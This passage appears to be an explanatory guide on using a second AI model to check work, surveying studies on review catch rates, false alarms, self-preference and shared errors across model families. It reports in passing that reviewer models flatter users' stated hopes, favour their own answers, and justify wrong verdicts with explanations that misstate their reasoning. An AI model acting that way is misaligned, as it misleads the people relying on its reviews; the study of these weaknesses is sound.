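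A review that never took place can look like one that found no problems. Song's data originally counted the 14 failed calls as reviews with no findings. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a pilot in which another company's model reviewed 20 finished coding turns and found some material problems. The paper describes the same fault in its own software, which could count a cancelled review as complete. In a chat window, this can happen when a file doesn't upload or a reply breaks off halfway. Before treating a lack of findings as a pass, the manager should check that the reviewer refers to something specific in her analysis.

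### Errors that are hard to catch

GPT-5.4 scored lowest on missing context and missing functions, even though it was explicitly asked whether anything was missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests this weakness separately. It gave models lists of acceptable answers to 240 vocabulary tasks and asked them to correct the lists. Some lists had two wrong entries added, and others had two right entries removed. The models named 71% to 86% of the wrong entries, but only 10% to 15% of the missing ones.

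Missing entries are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong ones, because the reviewer has to think of a missing entry itself, which means redoing part of the author's work. The largest model found more of the missing entries, but only by also proposing many additions that didn't belong. Using a stronger reviewer, or letting the reviewer see a pool of candidates, changed the size of the gap, but missing entries remained harder to catch.

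The gap is narrower in other settings. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave six models chains of reasoning about images, each with one deliberate fault. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of fabricated details, but only 30% to 68% of omitted steps. People also found omissions hardest to catch. The models' answers about omissions varied between attempts, so a single review could miss an omission that another review by the same model would catch.

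When work is based on a source document, a reviewer can use that source to find gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) deals with AI-written clinical notes, where the source document supplies possible omissions that a reviewer would otherwise have to think up. A user who wants a summary or minutes checked can likewise paste in the original, but a piece of analysis has no original to compare it with.

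Models are also weak at identifying damage that an AI agent causes while doing a task. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had models judge agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings, but only 24% of harmful side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12% of the side effects, and two smaller models labelled none correctly. An answer counted only if the judge named the right type of mistake, so some judges may have noticed the damage but given it a different label.

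Models find it harder to catch nearly correct citations than obviously wrong ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) planted wrong citations in legal texts, and models caught nearly all the easy ones. They caught far fewer when the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it. On the hardest examples, catch rates ranged from 37% to 61% for court opinions and from 52% to 83% for briefs. No model had both a high catch rate on these examples and few objections to valid citations.

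AI reviewers catch the smallest share of errors when spotting them takes knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the instruction files that software teams write to tell AI coding agents how to work on their projects. Claude's reviews caught 3.2% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, and those of OpenCode, a coding agent, caught 3.9%, although both wrote substantial reviews of the content. In one case, a person had objected that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist. OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths, which would have made a user more confident in the part that was wrong.

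Models also miss faults in ordinary code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases where models had approved faulty functions. In 37% of them, the model simply failed to detect wrong behaviour. In another 32%, it failed to account for the function's need to use other parts of the program, which were not in its input.

### False alarms and their causes

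In Song's experiment, 72% of the outside reviewers' objections matched no planted error. Some of these objections may have been correct, because the count includes any that identified real defects Opus 4.6 had introduced by accident. Nobody checked the unmatched objections by hand.

Apparent false alarms can far outnumber confirmed ones. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judge models flagged answers that had avoided a planted falsehood, which looked like false alarms. People examined 25 of these answers and found that 22 contained some other error, two had been labelled wrongly, and one was unclear, so none was a confirmed false alarm. The sample is small and the task is different, so this result doesn't show how many of Song's unmatched objections were sound. But it suggests checking who decided which alarms were false when reading any published false-alarm rate. On one set of 100 clinical notes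 cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, changing the definition of an error moved the rate that one judge reported from 35.2% to 9.1%.

Genuine false alarms have several causes, and some are easier for a non-expert to recognise than others.

**The reviewer lacks relevant knowledge.** Of the 1,995 unmatched objections from Song's outside reviewers, a keyword search linked 187 to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool associated with the author model didn't exist. A model's training text stops at some date and covers some products better than others, so the model can mistake something real for an invention because that text didn't include it. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were markedly worse at fact-checking claims about events after their training ended, and describes a case in which a model found the missing evidence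 through web search.

A possible example is in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents. GPT-4o wrongly objected to the year in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025. The paper attributes this to general oversensitivity in the model, but an early training cutoff would produce the same complaint. "This does not exist" is among the best objections a non-expert can get, because they can usually settle it in a minute with a search or the maker's website.

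**The reviewer can't see something.** In the study of faulty approvals above, models also rejected correct functions because the functions used code that wasn't in the excerpt, including parts of Java's standard library. Similarly, the clinic manager's reviewer might object that "the analysis doesn't say where the 120 comes from" when the number came from her own appointment book.

An objection can be accurate and still not call for a change, because the author may have made the trade-off on purpose. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) looked at how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer. They rejected 56.3% of its reviews. The most common reason, at 43.3% of the rejections, was that the problem wasn't real. In another 23.7%, the developer had made the trade-off on purpose.

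**The reviewer is too ready to object.** *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models a precise description of a task and a correct program for it, and the models often concluded that the program didn't meet the description. More elaborate instructions could make this worse, and could also lead a model to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that didn't reflect how it had reached that verdict. This cause of wrong objections is the most awkward for someone who can't judge the work, because they have to rely on the explanation.

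Severity labels don't help much in telling which objections match a planted error. Song's outside reviewers called 70% of their matched objections major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones, so a severe label multiplies the odds of a match by only about 1.3. For reviews by Opus 4.6 itself, the figures were 55% and 28%, and the multiplier was about 1.9.

An objection can be wrong even when many reviewers agree on it. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to attack the claim, wrongly agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that would let an attacker decode protected messages. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The same paper notes that curl, a popular program for transferring data, closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below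 5%.

### The clinic analysis

A reviewer could establish only one of the three flaws in the manager's analysis from the text alone, the percentage that contradicts the numbers on the page. GPT-5.4 caught about half of the inconsistencies in Song's test, but those were spread through whole tutorials and programs. An inconsistency on a single page with four numbers should be easier to catch.

The flaw in the statistical test is only partly visible, because the page gives the number of visits (2,000) but not the number of patients. A reviewer that knows how clinics work could point out that patients come back and ask whether the analysis allowed for this, but it couldn't tell whether these visits included any repeats. This is close to Song's missing-context category, where GPT-5.4 caught 26% of the errors and the author model caught 13% in a fresh session.

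No reviewer can find the change in record-keeping, because nothing on the page mentions it. At most, a reviewer could ask whether anything else changed at the clinic when the reminders began, and a decent one may well do so, because that is a standard question about before-and-after comparisons. The manager would still have to realize that the new way of recording missed visits is the answer.

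## Whether two different models make different mistakes

A reviewer from another model family may review the work better than the author model would. Its mistakes may also be unrelated to the author's, in which case few errors would get past both. Tests mostly support the first reason for choosing such a reviewer but not the second, because models from different companies are wrong on the same problems much more often than they would be by chance.

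### Whether another family reviews better

Lu and colleagues compared reviewers by verifier gain, which is the percentage of approved answers that were correct minus the percentage of all answers that were correct. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. Three sets were puzzles and calculations that a computer can generate (3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), and two were mathematics problems (GSM8K and AIME). The other four tested common sense and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. A reviewer received a question and an answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Each model reviewed its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

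Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the test, whose models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

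Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a strong reasoning model checks its work while it writes. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for its own mistakes, there are fewer left for it to find when it checks again.

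The other explanation is that models accept answers that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues measured resemblance in 132 pairs of different models by converting each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. The reviewing model accepted more of the other model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. For pairs from different model families, the gain from checking fell as the resemblance grew.

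Gains also varied by task, and were higher for mathematics problems, 3-SAT and Sudoku than for questions of fact. A finished Sudoku is quick to check even if it was slow to solve, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. At the clinic, a reviewer that doesn't know why repeat visits matter will approve the statistical test for the same reason the author chose it.

These results probably overstate the benefit of changing families. When a strong model checks other families, many of the authors are weaker than it is, and a weak author leaves more room for improvement. With the first assumed reviewer from the earlier calculations, the gain is about 2 points for an author that is right 95% of the time and 17 points for one that is right half the time. A strong author's mistakes also tend to be harder to spot, so a strong model would accept more wrong answers from itself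 even if it had no bias.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own text, which is called self-preference. Some public rankings of AI models therefore left out the model acting as judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked whether a judge also favours other models that make the same mistakes as it does.

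In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. Nine judge models then marked the open answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

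All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own. Some of those higher marks are deserved, since an accurate judge will resemble accurate models. But when Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model's accuracy, the link remained for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This is better evidence than Lu's averages that similarity itself affects the marks, although Goel and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect.

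"Favouring" may be a misleading word for what the judges did. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so if it makes the same mistake as the author, it will mark the wrong answer correct even if it has no preference for the author's style. This matters to the user because hiding who wrote the answer might reduce favouritism but would not help when both models make the same mistake.

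Neither study included the commercial models that most people would use as a reviewer. Lu and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and counted the same model before and after its final training as two families. Song's experiment did include commercial models, but it couldn't separate the benefit of a different family from that of a stronger reviewer. So a reviewer from a different family is probably the better choice if it is at least as capable as the model that did the work, but the size of the advantage on current models is uncertain.

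### Programs written separately

Engineers ran into shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program without talking to each other, and every version was run on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed", as quoted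 on Jack Ganssle's blog about embedded software. Some supporters of multiversion programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. It used the original specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Five coding tools running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening of 200 cases and were then tested on the million inputs.

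Twenty-seven of the 48 programs made no mistakes. The other 21 often failed together, with two or more failing on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points. Many instead found the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle that circle is much too big, so the program wrongly concludes that the points don't fit.

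Using a different tool helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same tool and 55% of pairs written by different tools.

Even so, majority voting was worthwhile. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. A vote removes mistakes that only one of the three programs makes, but not those that two of them share. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed on any input, so a user who compared a faulty program with one of those would have seen a difference every time the faulty program failed. This comparison would have worked because Codex got the geometry right, and coming from another company would not have helped if it had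 used the wrong circle too.

That experiment covered a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly smaller or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 224 programming problems. It excluded programs that failed three basic tests and examined where the rest went wrong.

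Their measure starts from the overlap that chance would produce. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independent failures would coincide on

F₁ × F₂ / T

tests on average. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should therefore have about one failure in common (3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9). Across all pairs, the actual overlap was about two standard deviations above the chance level. In the example, that would mean that two or three of the three failures coincide. The overlap was larger still on tests of extreme inputs, such as the largest size that the problem allows. Some tests are simply harder than others, which accounts for part of the overlap, but a user's questions also differ in difficulty.

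Programs written by different models had fewer failures in common than programs written by the same model. A majority vote among three programs from different models gave 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Programs failed on much the same tests whether Nogueira and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, find an unconventional solution, or just write the code. A user who rewords a question and sends it to the same model will probably get many of the same mistakes.

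### Choosing the same wrong answer

When both models get a question wrong, it is less of a problem if their answers differ, because the user will see them disagree. Giving the same wrong answer is more dangerous because the user can't tell it apart from agreement on the right answer.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. The 60% in the earlier calculations comes from one of their two leaderboards, which covered 71 models and four-option questions. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. The other leaderboard covered 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard chose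 the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

Coming from the same company modestly raised the rate at which two models' wrong answers coincided. The increase was about 2 percentage points on the leaderboard with 71 models, after adjusting for accuracy, and about 7 points on the larger leaderboard, where a shared underlying design added about 8 more. Using models from different families therefore lowers the rate, but most of the overlap remains.

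Two models with different names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between the two. Users of an AI product often can't tell which model it runs on.

Shared mistakes also distort a reviewer's verdicts. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models weaker than the one supplying the key and underrated stronger ones. The next table shows how, using invented numbers. The reviewer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and passes an answer only if it matches its own. When the reviewer and the model it checks are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

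| Per 100 questions | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, in truth | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that the reviewer passes | 55 | 75 |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer passes | 9 | 3 |
| Right answers that the reviewer objects to | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer objects to | 31 | 7 |
| Share the reviewer would call right | 64% | 78% |

The reviewer accepts 9 of the weaker author model's wrong answers because it gives the same answers itself, and it rejects only 5 of that model's right ones. It rejects 15 of the stronger author model's right answers because it gets those questions wrong, so 15 of its 22 objections to that model's work are mistaken. A user who has a weaker model check a stronger one's work should expect mistaken objections like these, because the reviewer cannot identify a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

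*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar, small test of newer models. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 four-option science questions from GPQA.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

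The result for Opus 4.7 could be a coincidence, but the other two results probably aren't. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on between 48% and 63% of the questions. Given the counts in the table, this means that at least a fifth, and possibly almost half, of their shared answers were wrong. The questions are hard, and GPT-4.1 got only about half of them right by itself, but a non-expert might want a second opinion on questions like these.

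GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was no better a guide to whether its answers were right. Ding also had data from 53 people who put GPQA questions to the GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. In about three quarters of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

Some of the overlap in multiple-choice tests comes from the test itself rather than from shared false beliefs. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version both avoided option D, choosing it about 15% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance, even after Ding shuffled the options. Two models with the same habit will pick the same answer more often, but the habit disappears when the question has no lettered options. Ding also found that some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give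 the true answer count as making the same mistake.

Forecasts don't have lettered options, so that habit doesn't affect them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes had since become known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of any two models correlated strongly, at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concluded that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

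The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, and that alone pushes the correlation up. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have a correlation of exactly 1, because both would miss by half in the same direction. If two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and are equally spread out, then

correlation of errors = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

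When half the events happen and forecasts typically vary by 25 percentage points, this comes to 0.8. So the models could produce a figure of 0.77 without sharing any particular fault. Kim and colleagues' third test has a similar weakness. It compared 20 models' ratings of job applications with human ratings, so any oddity in a human rating affects every model's error.

Spiro also found, more convincingly, that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A user who averaged the three forecasts would still get an estimate that was too high.

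### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Shared mistakes may not disappear as models improve. On the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It asks how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The basic formula is:

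similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three cases in the earlier table on blind re-solving show how the measure works. The models with independent errors agreed on 65.3% of questions, the rate expected by chance, so their similarity is 0. The pair with partly shared errors agreed on 79.2%, which gives a similarity of 0.4. Models that share every error score 1. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that give similar probabilities to the same options don't count as disagreeing completely if their top choices differ.

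Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The studies of code found something different. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models had less in common with other models. The pair with the least overlap was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had the most. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and also found little in common between the two best, Claude and Gemini. Their scores had a correlation of 0.12, while the correlations within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. These correlations show whether models do badly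 on the same tasks, but not whether they give the same wrong answers.

The difference may come from the type of work. Multiple-choice tests include wrong options designed to be tempting, and a strong model probably errs mainly where one of these is very tempting or the answer key is wrong. Programs can go wrong in many more ways. Weak models may all make the same simple mistakes, and once a model avoids those, other models are less likely to share its remaining mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so it would be rash to assume that two leading models' mistakes are either nearly independent or nearly identical.

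*Beyond Fluency* (2026) classifies the errors that four newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 and Kimi K3, made in Saudi dialect. GPT-5.6 invented facts 6 times, against 13 to 18 times for the others, but it made many formatting errors. Claude Opus 5 more often added irrelevant material. Ambiguous framing was the most common error for all four. The models clearly have different weaknesses, but two of them can still fail on the same request, and counts by error type don't show how often that happens.

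Agreement between better models can be more trustworthy even if their mistakes are more alike, because they make fewer of them. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of questions and both wrong on 3%, and that they give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases. They share a wrong answer on 2.1% of questions, and about 98% of the answers they agree on are right. For the earlier pair, which had 80% accuracy and less similar mistakes, the figure was 91%. However, a model's accuracy is an average over easy and hard questions. A user who asks mostly easy questions benefits, but one who asks a second model only when the question is hard may get results like those in the GPQA test.

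### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its errors and omissions. Spiro compared the models' forecasting biases with those of people who made forecasts on the site Metaculus before ChatGPT came out. On technology questions, both the models and the people overestimated the probability of events by about 25 percentage points. Across five subjects, their biases were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models picked up the bias from human writing. However, five subjects are very few, and there were only 16 technology questions from that period.

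Popular misconceptions are the most obvious mistakes for two models to share. If most web pages and introductory courses simplify a statistical test, two models can learn the same simplification from different pages. In the clinic example, two models could easily choose the same wrong test, because most introductions to statistics teach the standard comparison of two proportions, while the warning about repeat visits comes later, if at all.

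Some mistakes are shared because the problem itself has a tempting shortcut, which both people and models tend to take. According to Ron and colleagues, later work on the 1986 programs traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry. People wrote those programs, so shared training data can't explain the failures.

Similar training methods may add to the overlap. After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on how to respond, often using people's ratings of its answers. Spiro suggests that this further training pushes models from different companies towards the same habits. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits Spiro's suggestion but doesn't prove it. They also looked at models built on Mamba, a different design from the one most language models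 use, and concluded that a new design may not be enough to make models differ.

The last source of shared mistakes is the user's own request. Suppose the manager writes, "Our reminders reduced missed appointments. How big was the effect?" The manager has assumed that the reminders caused the fall. The first model may challenge that assumption, but if it doesn't, a second model given the same question starts from the same assumption. In blind re-solving, the second model doesn't see the first model's answer, but it still receives any errors in the question.

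Models can also interpret a vague request differently. The missile specification didn't make clear how programs should measure a certain angle. Two readings were equivalent in exact mathematics but gave different results once the program had to round its numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's failing programs used a different reading from the reference program. A disagreement like this is useful to the user because it shows that the request has two meanings, but both models may choose the same unintended meaning.

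### Better than the author, but not independent

An outside model can review work better than the model that wrote it and still share many of the author's mistakes. The next table shows how both can be true in blind re-solving. Each model is right on 80% of questions in every row. The two lower rows repeat cases from the earlier table. The figures for asking the same model again assume that both attempts are wrong on 16% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 90% of those cases.

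| Second answer comes from | Shared wrong answers per 100 questions | Correct when the answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 14.4 | 84% |
| A model from another family | 7.2 | 91% |
| A model with independent errors | 1.3 | 98% |

On these numbers, using a checker from a different model family halves the number of wrong answers that go unnoticed, which is worth the small effort of pasting the question into another window. But it still leaves more than five times as many as there would be if the two models' errors were independent. Someone who assumed independence would expect about 2 in 100 of the agreed answers to be wrong, when the true figure was 9.

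A reviewer's ability therefore matters more than whether it comes from a different model family. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least overlap with Opus 4.6 but found fewer of the errors than Opus 4.6 did. Between two models of similar ability, the one from another family is the better choice. A third and a fourth model are likely to add less because they have probably learned the same misconceptions, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

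## What the reviewer is shown and asked to do

The manager decides what goes into the reviewer model's chat window, though she can't make the model more capable. She can choose whether to stay in the old conversation or start a new one, whether to include her original request, whether to name the model that wrote the analysis, and whether to ask for a verdict or a list of faults. Most of these choices affect how readily the reviewer objects, but fewer of them make its objections more accurate.

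### A fresh session or the same conversation

If she asks for the review in the same conversation that produced the analysis, the reviewer reads her hopes for the reminder system and the author model's earlier reasoning along with the page it has to check. Both are written as if the result were settled, so the reviewer is more likely to agree. Psychologists call the human version of this anchoring, where people start from the answer in front of them and don't adjust it enough.

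A fresh session hides the earlier conversation from the reviewer, but the answer itself can still influence its judgment. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, fresh-session reviews scored only slightly higher than same-conversation reviews (an F1 of 28.6% versus 27.1%), and the gap could easily be chance. The fresh-session reviewer also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fresh session. A fresh session may still be worth using because opening a new chat takes almost no effort.

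Reviewers can do very badly even in a fresh session. In *Verification Mirage*, Ruinan Jin and colleagues gave six image-and-text models questions about medical images, such as what kind of scan an image is or where a lesion lies. Each model was then shown the image, the question and its own answer in a new session, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect" with a brief reason.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and a little over 80% of their right ones, so their verdicts hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

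### The original request and the sources

A reviewer that sees only the work can't tell whether it answers the question. For example, if a manager wanted to find out whether reminders worked and the work compares two periods, the reviewer wouldn't know that the comparison was meant to answer that question, which it can't do by itself.

The request can also bias the review, because it often reveals what the user wants to hear. Models tend to agree with views the user seems to hold, which researchers call sycophancy. This probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, since people like agreement. "I'm sending this to the board tonight, can you confirm it's fine?" invites approval, and "another AI wrote this rubbish" invites objections.

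A user can test how much a hint affects a particular reviewer by sending it the same work in two fresh sessions, hinting in one that the work is right and in the other that it is wrong. If the verdict follows the hint, she has learned very little about the work. For the real review, the manager should include her question, worded neutrally: "Patients missed 120 of 1,000 visits before the clinic introduced reminders and 90 of 1,000 afterwards. What can the clinic conclude?"

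Source material helps if it bears on the point in dispute. Jin and colleagues showed this with 40 scans, each with one region whose position they knew. Five models judged claims such as "the centre of the region is left of the middle of the image". In some runs the researchers also gave the models the region's horizontal position, which settles the claim, and in others its vertical position, which is true but irrelevant.

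| Extra fact | Attempts that gave the right verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Irrelevant position | 44% |
| Relevant position | 57% |

These models were weak, since even 57% is poor when the prompt contains the deciding fact, but the comparison between the rows is still useful. At the clinic, a list of appointments with a code for each patient would let a reviewer see the repeat visits, while the reminder system's brochure would only make the prompt longer.

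### Naming or hiding the author

Models tend to favour their own text, so hiding the author's name seems an obvious precaution. Jin and colleagues tested how much bias remains when the name is hidden. They had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model wrote each answer. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a mistake.

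Some reviewers accept more than others, and some authors make more convincing mistakes, so the researchers adjusted for both. After that adjustment, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the reviewer's own. If a reviewer accepts half of the other models' wrong answers (odds of 1 to 1), a factor of 2.3 means it accepts 70% of its own, and a factor of 8.5 means it accepts 89%.

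The models may have preferred their own style, or they may have made the same mistake twice. A smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers helps to separate these explanations, because a preference for their own style should apply to both. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, but on average by 7 percentage points more when the answer was wrong. A preference for their own style therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although the extra 7 points came mainly from three of the six models.

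A user worried about this bias should use a different reviewer, because disguising the author leaves much of the bias in place. Tests across model families support this. Leaving out the author's name still makes sense, since the reviewer doesn't need it and a well-known name could make the reviewer more deferential.

### A verdict or a list of faults

If the reviewer is asked only "is this right?", it can answer from a general impression. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, put this question to small open models and recorded how much probability each gave to the reply "Yes". They scored the models by AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that the reviewer is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 51% and 53% on three of the four tests and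 60% on the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems. These models could not reason before replying. Current chat models usually can, so they should do better.

Asking for specific faults makes the reviewer connect each objection to a passage and give a reason for it, which the user can sometimes check. But a request such as "list the errors in this analysis" implies that there are some, and a reviewer can always comply by inventing a few.

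Users can also tell the reviewer how strict to be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, grade explanations that four models had written for a sample of 400 texts, with up to five points for each of nine qualities. Its grades were very generous, even though the instructions asked it to be very critical and not to find fault where there was none. Overton then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The four models' average scores for coherence fell from between 4.8 and 4.9 to between 3.6 and 4.5, and scores became more spread out.

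Overton didn't test whether the harsher scores were more accurate, and the averages give little evidence that they were. One of the four models had done best at the underlying task, and another was included as a weak performer for comparison. The gap between their average scores across the nine qualities grew only from 0.02 points to 0.04. When told to be harsh, GPT-OSS also marked down its own explanations far more than the other models' explanations, which suggests that the instruction can affect some models' scores more than others.

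Telling a reviewer to be harsh probably makes it object more often to everything, including correct work. The next table shows the effect this would have. The neutral row is the first assumed reviewer from the earlier calculations, checking an author that is wrong 20% of the time. The rates in the other two rows are invented.

| Instruction | Wrong work it objects to | Right work it objects to | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after an objection |
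|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 5% | 14% | 67% |
| Neutral | 60% | 20% | 11% | 43% |
| Harsh | 75% | 40% | 9% | 32% |

On these numbers, a pass from the harsh reviewer is slightly stronger evidence that the work is correct than a pass from the neutral reviewer, but an objection is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Harsh wording may still suit a user who can check objections, because a false alarm then wastes only time. A user who cannot check them is probably better off with neutral wording.

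### Answering before seeing the answer

If the reviewer solves the problem again without seeing the first answer, that answer can't influence it. Jin and colleagues tested this on answers they knew to be wrong, using the same model both times. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it.

Under a stricter check, the second attempt corrected 125 of 1,503 wrong answers, or 8%. It repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 76% of cases, and gave some other wrong or unclear answer in 16%. The models made much the same mistake without the first answer's influence, so that influence was not the main problem.

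Re-solving the problem worked less well than critiquing the answer. A reviewer that accepted every answer consistent with its own second attempt accepted about 90% of the wrong ones. Re-solving after a critique helped a little. On one of the five datasets, rejecting an answer if either the critique or the second attempt went against it cut false acceptances from 72% to 65% but raised false alarms from 15% to 19%. A reviewer from another model family would probably repeat fewer of the errors made by the model that wrote the answer.

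In an intermediate approach, the reviewer writes down what the evidence shows before it sees the answer, then judges the answer. Models that worked this way accepted about 59% of the wrong answers, fewer than with either a plain verdict or re-solving.

The wording of that first step also matters, as an example in *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. When asked which hemisphere of a brain looked abnormal on a scan, three of four leading models answered "right". The lesion was on the patient's left, which appears on the right of the picture because radiologists view such scans as if facing the patient. Asking the question again produces the same answer, because the question leads to the same misreading. A model asked only to describe the picture, without seeing the question or the answer, can report an abnormality on the right side of the image. Comparing that description with the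 answer then exposes the mismatch.

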